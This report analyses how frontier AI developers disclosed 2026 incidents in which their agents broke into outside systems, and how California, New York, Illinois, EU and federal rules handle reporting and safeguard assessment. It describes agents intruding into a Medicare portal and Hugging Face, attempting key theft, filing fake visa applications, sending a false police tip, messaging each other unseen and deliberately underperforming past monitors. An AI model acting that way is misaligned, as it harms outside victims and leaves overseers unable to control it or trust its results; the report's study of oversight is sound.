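From 1 January 2027, the office must produce a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The attorney general must do the same for whistleblowers' reports. These reports will give outsiders their first official figures, but they won't show which company had which incident. A low number could mean that little went wrong, that developers missed or concealed incidents, or that the incidents hurt nobody.

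State attorneys general can also act without a law like SB 53. On 4 August, a multistate letter on the letterhead of the Iowa Attorney General (2026) criticised OpenAI for failing to confirm that its test environment was isolated before the Hugging Face breach. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June over the launch of ChatGPT, alleging deceptive practices and disregard for safety warnings.

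### The complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53 is much stronger at making developers follow their own frameworks than at ensuring that their safeguards are adequate. A large developer that fails to follow its framework can face a penalty even if nobody was harmed. The first public test of this came within weeks of the law taking effect.

In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and its first to be rated High for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework. The group argued that the High rating required special safeguards against a model acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place before release (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

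OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It interpreted the framework as requiring those safeguards only when high cyber risk is combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in proxy tests, and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the intent in the safety report it released with the model.

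The Midas Project replied that a less advanced OpenAI model had already led the world in tests of autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the wording was unambiguous.

OpenAI published its interpretation at launch, before the complaint, which counts in its favour. But its defence depends on a measurement that it admits it cannot make definitively. And if OpenAI calls its own safety commitment ambiguous, outsiders had little chance of knowing what it had promised.

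A court would have to decide what the framework meant. SB 53 protects a developer's good-faith statements if they were reasonable at the time, which could cover what OpenAI said about its compliance, but it doesn't protect a failure to follow the framework. Nolan put the possible penalties in the millions, which would require several violations because the law caps the penalty for each at $1 million.

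Nolan's report confirms that the Midas Project made its allegation publicly and that OpenAI replied, but it is less clear whether the group also filed a formal complaint with the state. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so it is not known whether enforcement has begun.

Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said that SB 53 asks companies to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. Because a company can be penalized for breaking a precise commitment, the law gives developers a reason to promise less and to use vague terms that are almost impossible to violate. The duty to publish and justify material changes is a partial check, because a company that weakens its promises must do so publicly.

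### OpenAI's request for a stronger law

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had supported only after the governor signed it. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites a Politico report that the Hugging Face breach fell outside the state's disclosure rules. OpenAI wanted the law to cover models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information.

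The change in the type of harm matters more than the extension to training, because SB 53 already covers incidents from internal use once a model passes the computing threshold. If the new definition also applied to reporting, developers would have to report a break-in even if nobody was injured. That would cover Hugging Face and probably the Medicare portal. It would most likely not cover the German wiki, because the agents there mainly posted messages on a public site. The alleged attempt to steal keys at RubyGems might count if "could" includes failed attempts.

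OpenAI made the request in the last days of California's legislative session, and according to Politico, it was unclear whether the changes could pass in time. The proposal would close a real gap, even if it also lets OpenAI advertise how well its unreleased models can hack and then take credit for slowing them down. The Next Web attributes that cynical view to a Business Insider journalist.

SB 53's yearly review is unlikely to close this gap. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but the law doesn't require it to review what counts as a critical safety incident.

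### New York's shorter deadlines

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that the bill imposed broad obligations without enough detail. On 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that aligned it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows that the two laws use the same computing and revenue thresholds. The text published by the New York State Senate opens with California's finding about leading the world in AI, with the state's name changed.

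The laws differ mainly in how quickly a developer must report and what happens if it doesn't. The details for New York come from IRMI, a publisher of insurance and risk guidance.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred, or from learning enough for a reasonable belief that it did |
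| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Yearly state report | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |

New York's "reasonable belief" standard leaves a company less room than California's "discovered" to delay reporting while it investigates. OpenAI had recorded the Medicare intrusion by 12 August. If both laws had been in force and had required a report, it would have been due in New York by 15 August and in California by 27 August. OpenAI could have argued for a later deadline in California on the grounds that it had not "discovered" the incident until it finished checking the facts.

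The deadline doesn't help if the event isn't reportable. Because the amendments closely followed California's law, New York's definition probably has a similar gap.

New York can adapt its rules more easily, however. Davis Wright Tremaine says the act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make and enforce rules. California's Office of Emergency Services can make regulations under SB 53 only to recognise equivalent federal standards. The New York regulator's yearly report must also include any changes it recommends to the act, not just to the definitions of who is covered. In New York, a developer that wants to send its summaries of internal risk less often than every three months needs the regulator's agreement, whereas in California it only has to specify a reasonable schedule.

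Neither the public nor the victims of an incident can sue under the RAISE Act, so they depend on the state to act.

### Illinois's audits and California's auditor registry

Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits from 2028, filling a gap in both the California and New York laws. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it uses outside assessors, but a company could presumably answer that it uses them rarely. An early draft of SB 53 included annual third-party audits from 2030, but the legislature dropped them.

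These audits could matter a great deal, because developers scored lowest on outside assurance in independent gradings. Their value will depend on whether auditors judge the safeguards themselves or only check that a company followed its framework, and on whether they test systems as well as read records.

Illinois will also need enough auditors who don't depend on the companies they audit. The pool is small. Irregular, which tested Astra for OpenAI, had also built the faulty cyber tests at all four developers whose models broke into real organisations.

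California's new AB 1405 sets up a registry of AI auditors, which should make it easier to see who does this work. A registry is most useful where companies have to hire an auditor listed on it, and SB 53 doesn't currently require that. Illinois, by contrast, will require companies to use an auditor.

### The White House accord and the call for immediate disclosure

The federal measures cover more kinds of incident than the state laws do, but they are not legally binding in the same way. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, signed a voluntary accord. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Following the accord could give companies the kind of outside audit that Illinois will require, but they would face no legal penalty for breaking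 it.

The tone changed ten days later, after Anthropic told the government about incidents it had discovered in late September. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) reported in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that one of the company's models had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website during testing, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them. An Anthropic model had also sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder.

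On 9 October, the leaders of the White House's Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for advanced AI) responded that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. They called this "not optional".

It is difficult to see how the government would enforce the statement, which Axios called a mandate. The statement doesn't define an incident, specify a penalty or set a deadline in days, so a company that wants to comply can't tell whether "immediately" gives it a day or a week to check its logs. The Force does have some leverage, because its co-chairs include the head of the Federal Trade Commission and a senior Pentagon official, and AI companies have good reasons to stay on friendly terms with both.

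The statement covers events that SB 53 does not. A fake visa application injures nobody, so California would require a report only if the model had also deceived Anthropic in a way that showed increased catastrophic risk.

### The ten federal practices

A week later, NIST, NSA and CISA published a far more careful document, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It sets out ten voluntary practices for preventing, detecting, handling and reporting incidents in which AI agents exceed their limits. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, described it as the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing the environments where developers test models.

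Its best feature may be its definition of an "SI control incident". Such an incident occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the limits its operator set, whether or not this affects anyone outside the company. If an attacker tricks an agent into misbehaving, the agencies treat the action as instructed, so it doesn't count. The Medicare intrusion would clearly qualify, and the German wiki probably would too. The document also defines a near miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident.

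The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises the three practices on reporting. Developers should notify everyone whose systems their agents compromised, even those that were not the final target, and share timelines and transcripts with the people responding. They should file any reports the law requires, then voluntarily tell NIST and the NSA about incidents and near misses, with an explanation of the agent's behaviour. They should also share information publicly where appropriate.

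The agencies advise developers to check, before restarting, that their strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying what the agent did, and to document the decision and the remaining risk they have accepted. When OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, its fixes failed within a day, which a replay might have shown beforehand. The recommended record would also be a small adequacy assessment, written while it could still change the decision.

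*NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026), an opinion piece by a security vendor, objects that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The guidance does recommend that developers notify victims and help them respond, so this seems too harsh a criticism of the text. It is a fairer criticism of a voluntary scheme, because victims cannot insist on notice or help and may not know there is any to ask for.

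The practices may still acquire some legal force. The National Law Review expects courts and others to use them as a benchmark for whether a developer acted reasonably. The article also advises companies to consider having lawyers direct their investigations, which can keep the findings confidential. This is normal legal advice, but it works against the openness the practices are meant to encourage.

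SB 53 also lets a developer follow a federal guidance document instead of California's reporting rules if the state's Office of Emergency Services designates that document. To qualify, the document must be intended to address catastrophic risk, and its reporting standards must be at least roughly as strict as the state's. A developer that chooses this option violates state law if it fails to meet the federal standards. New York's act has a similar option, but the developer must also send the state copies of its federal reports. The ten practices might not qualify as they stand, because their voluntary reports appear to have no fixed deadline. If the agencies added one, a company that opted in could have to send California reports on incidents in which nobody was hurt.

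## Why developers lag, with the cases compared

The table compares the main incidents of 2026. Numbers in brackets are days, counted from the start of the event in the third column and from the day the developer learned of it in the later columns.

| Incident | Began | Developer knew | Authority told | Those affected told | Public told, and by whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July (9) | By 23 July (3 or fewer) | 20 July (0) | Breach: 16 July, by Hugging Face. OpenAI's role: 21 July, by OpenAI (1) |
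| OpenAI, German wiki | 11 May | Unknown, but reportedly weeks before 4 September | Disputed | Unknown | 4 September, by outside researchers |
| OpenAI, RubyGems | 5 May | Unknown | No formal report by 18 September | Apparently not by OpenAI | Attack: May, by RubyGems. OpenAI's role: 11 September, by outside researchers |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 19 June (Australian date) | By 12 August (54 or fewer) | AI Safety Institute: 19 September (38 or more) | 10 September (29 or more) | Late September, by Australia's prime minister (38 or more) |
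| OpenAI, Irregular's test | Unknown | 29 July | Unknown | Apparently by 4 August (6 or fewer) | 4 August, by OpenAI (6) |
| Anthropic, first three breaches | April | 24 July (85–114) | Unknown | From 27 July (3) | 30 July, by Anthropic (6) |
| Anthropic, fourth breach | January | August (182–242) | Unknown | By 9 September (39 or fewer) | 9 September, by Anthropic (9–39) |
| Google, Irregular's test | May | End of July (about 60–90) | Date unknown | By 18 September (about 50 or fewer) | 18 September, by Google after press questions (about 50) |
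| Meta, Irregular's test | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 5 August, apparently by the press first |

Most of these dates come from the developers themselves. The date of OpenAI's notice to the EU about Hugging Face is better supported. Swissinfo's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed on 23 July that OpenAI had sent a notification. OpenAI therefore told the EU within three days of linking its agents to the attack, inside the Code's five-day limit. The spokesperson gave no details, so the notice may have fallen well short of the initial report the Code describes.

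OpenAI fills five of the nine rows, but it isn't necessarily the worst at reporting, since it has searched a very large volume of its own logs and outside researchers have traced its agents across the public web. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* says that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI also reported such incidents months after the fact. A company with no row may have had no incidents or may not have looked for them.

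For the adequacy of safeguards, it matters more who wrote each assessment and who else could check it.

| Document or decision | Author | Outside check | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk report, August 2026 | Anthropic | None required; METR reviewed one section of the February report | Yes, with redactions |
| Safeguards Report for GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Outsiders tested the model; no known outside review of the report | Summary only |
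| Decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | Unknown | Mainly through the press |
| Model reports under the EU Code | Each signatory | Independent evaluators, or a justification for using none | Summaries, in some cases |
| Yearly framework assessments under the EU Code | Each signatory | None required | Not required |
| Model card for Grok 4, July 2025 | xAI | Unknown | Missing at release |

The developers wrote, or should have written, every document in this table. METR's review of one section of Anthropic's February report is the closest any outsider has publicly come to judging a full argument with access to its supporting evidence.

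### Failure to detect

In all five rows with enough dates to compare, the developer took longer to discover the incident than to tell those affected. The difference is largest for Anthropic, which took about three months to find its first three breaches and three days to start warning the victims. Google learned of its breaches only because its contractor told it. Slow detection therefore accounts for more of the total delay than anything else.

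It explains less about the Hugging Face incident than the table suggests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first message between the agents to 12 May, 69 days before the company connected its agents with the attack. Some of its staff had noticed such messages long before the company made that connection, but it failed to pass the information on to the people handling its security. Better monitoring alone would not have fixed that failure.

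Similarly, in the Medicare case, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged to Australia's prime minister that the company had problems with its protocols, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, which draws on the BBC.

Other cases count against this explanation. OpenAI's leaders reportedly knew about the German wiki for weeks before the researchers published. The six misalignment cases that OpenAI released on 16 September are clearer evidence, because the company gave the dates it found them. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists discoveries on 25 May, 9 July and 9 August, delays of 114, 69 and 38 days.

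### Unclear thresholds

The wiki, RubyGems and Google cases all fit the view that companies stay silent because the rules don't clearly require disclosure. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project told Fortune that the US transparency laws passed so far wouldn't cover events like the wiki incident, and that voluntary disclosure "has its limits".

Arnold and Llerena identify a deeper flaw in the state laws. To decide whether an incident is reportable, a company may have to establish whether its model deceived it and whether the event shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An investigation should answer those questions, and one purpose of a report is to let the authorities begin investigating. If companies must answer them before reporting, they will fail to report many of the incidents that most need investigating.

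But the Hugging Face breach is a strong counterexample, because OpenAI notified the Commission within three days even though experts disagree about whether the AI Act covered it. Küsters takes the narrower view in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*. Because the threshold was unclear, OpenAI could choose whether to report, and it chose differently in different cases.

How OpenAI classified each event may be part of the reason. It handled the Hugging Face event as a security incident, which has an established procedure, but treated the wiki event as misalignment, which The Next Web likened to a research finding. Security teams are used to warning people quickly. Researchers usually wait to publish until their findings are complete, so an incident treated as research could go undisclosed for months without anyone deciding to hide it.

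Unclear thresholds also can't explain why OpenAI was late to notify Services Australia, because it didn't need a legal definition to tell the agency that an AI agent had been inside its portal.

### Legal exposure and reputation

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) predicted four reasons developers would hold back from reporting. A report might reveal trade secrets, damage the company's reputation or increase its legal liability, and its competitors might not report their own incidents. Three of the researchers did the work at Google DeepMind.

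The wiki case is the best evidence for the reputational motive. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, citing Reuters, says that OpenAI officials kept the incident quiet while executives dealt with the fallout from Hugging Face. This suggests that they wanted to avoid a second scandal, though one would expect the same from an overstretched management team. A spokesperson told Reuters that OpenAI's legal team had not discouraged an investigation, which leaves open whether anyone discouraged disclosure.

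Disclosing an incident carries legal risk. After OpenAI disclosed its role at Hugging Face, 15 states demanded that it preserve evidence, and California's attorney general reportedly began investigating. A company that sees this happen after a fairly prompt disclosure may well be slower to disclose next time. The Commission says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and act legal compares this to EU data protection law, under which reporting a breach doesn't automatically lead to sanctions. But the Commission's assurance doesn't prevent American prosecutions or private lawsuits.

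The order of the disclosures also fits this explanation. Outsiders revealed OpenAI's role in the wiki and RubyGems incidents, and Google confirmed its breaches only after reporters asked. Even OpenAI's quick announcement about Hugging Face came after the victim had made the breach public.

Legal and reputational risks don't make silence inevitable. Anthropic, the main counterexample, faced much the same risks as its rivals but published its four breaches without waiting for the press to report them. It also disclosed the long gap in its filters against biological weapons, which no outsider seemed likely to find.

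### Competition and release pressure

There is good evidence that competition affects assessments of safeguards. xAI released Grok 4 without the model card it had promised, and Anthropic cited competitors when it dropped its pledge to pause. Altman criticised companies that say "we will only be responsible if other companies are responsible", according to Financial Express. Anthropic's current policy is uncomfortably close to that description, because whether the company must delay a highly capable model depends partly on what its competitors do.

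The evidence on why incident reports were late is circumstantial. OpenAI decided that Astra was safe enough to release, and launched it, after identifying the Medicare intrusion but before telling the agency. It also stayed silent about the wiki for some of those weeks. A company about to launch its most powerful model has an obvious reason not to announce that its agents have been breaking into computer systems, but nobody has shown that the launch influenced either delay.

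OpenAI's other decisions that summer and autumn suggest otherwise. It paused training on its latest models for two weeks and later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Both decisions cost it more commercially than e-mailing the Australian government would have.

Competition may also explain why companies now ask for rules. OpenAI and Anthropic told Australia's parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to report intrusions by their agents, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. Kolt and colleagues' fourth reason predicts this, because a company loses less by reporting if its rivals must report too. Companies whose incidents are already public also have little to lose by making the offer.

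### No agreed method for judging adequacy

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which covers its legal duties, shows how hard it is to judge whether safeguards are adequate. It sorts models into three tiers of loss-of-control risk, but OpenAI calls them "exploratory" except where they concern AI that improves itself. A model reaches the second tier if it can do the work of a human expert on long, complex tasks and can "reliably evade detection" across a variety of tests, including detection by monitors that read its reasoning.

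It is unclear whether Astra meets the second condition, because OpenAI's monitors usually missed its deliberate underperformance in one test but caught all its successful attacks in another. OpenAI doesn't specify how often a model must escape detection to count as "reliably" evading it, so two honest assessors could put Astra in different tiers from the same results.

The framework has no tiers for harmful manipulation, although the Code requires signatories to define measurable ones for that risk. OpenAI says it is still developing an approach. The published framework is only a summary of what the AI Office receives, so the fuller version may include these tiers.

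Anthropic's August report has a similar problem. Its argument led to a rating of "very low", but the published rating was "low", and readers have no shared method for judging which is more accurate.

The lack of a method explains why assessments are vague and difficult to compare, but not why some are missing or wrong about simple facts. xAI did not need a theory of acceptable risk to publish Grok 4's test results, and Anthropic did not need one to discover the gap in its filters. The lack of a method also has little to do with late incident reports, since a company can tell a victim what happened without first deciding how dangerous its model is.

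### Too few qualified assessors

Assessors are scarce. The AI Office's evaluation unit is small, and four leading developers relied on Irregular for cyber tests. If more firms had done this work, one faulty setup would have affected fewer developers.

But in the best-documented outside investigation, the company's terms limited the work more than the number of experts did. The dates that OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine left out the warning signs in May, so more researchers would have missed them too. In a letter to Altman on 9 September, the US senator Blumenthal (2026) said he was troubled by reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing of its failures. His letter repeats those reports and isn't independent evidence, but METR's published terms support the substance of the complaint.

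OpenAI's governance framework also makes outside help optional, since the company "may" seek input from external experts when it judges risks or the sufficiency of its safeguards. A shortage of experts therefore matters less than it would if the company had to hire them.

### Duties that conflict across jurisdictions

The rules for frontier AI developers conflict only slightly, although companies that operate worldwide often complain about such conflicts. Arnold and Llerena note that California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically. OpenAI uses a single framework for both California's law and the EU Code, which it probably couldn't do if the two were incompatible.

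Deadlines do differ, and HSF Kramer (2026), a law firm, advises organisations to assume that several reporting deadlines will run at once after an attack by an AI agent. This means more paperwork, but a company that meets the shortest deadline will usually meet the others too. OpenAI's point that governments differ on how much analysis they want before a company reports is somewhat stronger. Neither difference explains the Medicare delay, because Australia had no reporting deadline that could have conflicted with any other.

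### Enforcement that began only in August 2026

The record so far doesn't show that reporting improved after 2 August, when the AI Office gained the power to impose fines. Reporting should have improved then if weak enforcement were the main cause of the lag. OpenAI notified the Commission about Hugging Face ten days before that date. It stayed silent about the wiki into September, and it had still filed no formal report on RubyGems by 18 September, Euractiv reported. Google also kept its breaches from the public for most of August and September.

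These cases are few, and the law may not have required reports in all of them. The office has also never used its power to fine anyone, so companies may not fear it much.

The late start probably did more to delay outside checks on safeguards. In July, Anthropic had let the EU's cybersecurity agency examine its Mythos model, but the Commission was still negotiating the terms of its own tests, Swissinfo reported. The Commission could not insist on access then but can now, so future delays of this kind will be harder to excuse.

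### The case for investigating first

OpenAI warns no one until it is confident that an incident has occurred. Wanting some confidence is reasonable, because a false alarm wastes the time of people who may be dealing with real attacks, and a hasty report can mislead them, as Anthropic's first account of its breaches partly did. Arnold and Llerena also accept that demands for rapid reports could distract staff who are still trying to contain an incident.

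All of this is an argument against sending a complete report quickly, but a much weaker one against sending a two-line warning that an agent has probably been in someone's system. Where speed would interfere with containment, Arnold and Llerena suggest sending a simple notice first and a fuller report once the event is over. The EU Code already uses staged reporting, and Freshfields notes that draft EU guidance on high-risk systems also allows an initial, incomplete report.

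OpenAI's procedure makes early notice less likely. Under its governance framework, staff first investigate and contain an incident, then check whether the law requires a report and gather material for it from the investigation. The company promises to meet any legal deadline, but where there is none, as in Australia, nothing in the procedure prompts staff to send an early warning.

Developers also want confidentiality, and they have a stronger case for it. Attackers could learn a new technique from a detailed report, and rivals could learn how a model works. Naming a victim may also expose it to further attacks.

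Kolt and colleagues propose sending different information to different recipients. Governments would receive everything, while other developers and independent experts would see the risks and countermeasures, with the company's name removed where necessary. Only developers that contributed reports would receive them. Companies could also pay a deposit on joining and get it back gradually if they took part in good faith. The scheme would meet most objections to reporting without telling the public much. It also means a company can't cite the need for secrecy as a reason to keep an incident from a regulator.

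### Aviation

Aviation is the usual model for reporting near misses. In the United States, pilots can send confidential reports of their own mistakes to NASA, which has run the scheme since 1976 and has no power to punish them. The aviation regulator can punish them, but it generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. The scheme's long survival suggests that pilots trust it, but doesn't show how much of the reporting is due to the waiver and how much to a profession in which admitting mistakes is normal.

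AI developers could copy parts of this. Australia plans to give companies that report in time some protection from penalties. Kolt and colleagues propose legal safe harbours, though they would model them on environmental and financial regulation. They also note that aviation regulators can carry out sweeping inspections of new aircraft technology. Protecting those who report is easier to justify when the regulator can also carry out its own inspections.

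The analogy with aviation fails in at least two ways. A pilot who nearly hits another aircraft usually notices, whereas Anthropic took months to learn that its models had broken into real companies, so legal protection would not have produced a report in April. Removing a pilot's name from a report also hides who wrote it, because there are so many pilots. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and Kolt and colleagues concede that readers could sometimes guess the developer from the tests described.

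The pilot's waiver also protects an individual rather than a company. An engineer at an AI company who sees something alarming normally tells a manager, and the company decides whether to tell anyone else. A confidential channel for employees, like the AI Office's whistleblower tool, therefore resembles the aviation scheme more than a reporting duty on companies does.

### Cybersecurity

Cybersecurity relies more on deadlines. Under NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity law, covered organisations must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month, according to HSF Kramer. These stages resemble the Code's, but the deadlines are considerably shorter.

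Deadlines alone don't guarantee speed. Services Australia, the agency that OpenAI kept waiting for 29 days, has often been slower with its own notices. The law gave it 30 days to assess a suspected data breach. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* reports a federal audit's finding that, of 165 breaches the agency reported to Australia's privacy regulator between 2018–19 and 2024–25, it reported 117 (71%) at least 50 days after becoming aware of them. IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work* adds that the agency processed only 27% of confirmed breaches within the required time.

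The audit reported that the agency's performance improved in the first quarter of 2025–26, soon after it launched a service for notifying affected customers. An internal audit had earlier recommended a central register of suspected breaches, though the federal auditors had not verified whether the agency adopted it. The timing suggests that administrative capacity helped, but one quarter is little evidence and the auditors did not establish the cause. AI developers also need staff responsible for sending notices.

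Under NIS2's cybersecurity rules, an organisation reports attacks on itself. In most of the AI incidents, however, the developer's own agent was the attacker, and the victim often did not know about the attack. HSF Kramer notes that the victim will face scrutiny of its own security under data protection law, "whoever, or whatever, the attacker was". A developer that delays its warning therefore also delays the victim's chance to investigate and report.

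### What rules can fix and what needs better measurement

Suppose a law had required developers to warn an affected organisation within 72 hours of reasonably suspecting that their agent had been in its systems. Services Australia would have heard about the intrusion 57 days after it happened, or sooner, instead of 83:

*54 days to identify it + 3 days to report it = 57 days*

The same law would have changed little in Anthropic's first three breaches. Anthropic already met that standard, but the victims went months without a warning because the company didn't know there was anything to report.

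A legal duty to tell victims would still be worth having, because it would remove the least defensible delays. Legislators could also require reports when an agent breaks out of its limits, whether or not anyone is harmed, as the federal agencies' definition of a control incident already suggests. That would settle most of the arguments about the wiki, RubyGems and Medicare cases. They could also state whether the research exemption covers tests that affect outsiders, and stop companies from choosing which weeks an investigator may examine, and none of these changes requires new science.

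Detection is harder to legislate for. If reporting deadlines run from when a company becomes aware of an incident, a company that reads fewer of its logs will face fewer deadlines. A law can reduce this problem by requiring companies to monitor their agents, keep the records and search them regularly. The Code is weak here, since signatories need only "consider" its list of monitoring methods. But a law can't ensure that the monitoring works. Anthropic searched its records in earnest in July and still missed the January breach.

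Regulators can require a company to assess in writing whether its safeguards are adequate before release, show the assessment to someone independent, and state in advance which test result would stop the launch. OpenAI and Anthropic could state that result for their next models without waiting for a law. But nobody can yet require a reliable figure for the remaining risk, because it would depend on tests of models that may recognise a test or hide their reasoning. Better rules would expose that uncertainty sooner, but researchers have to find ways to reduce it.
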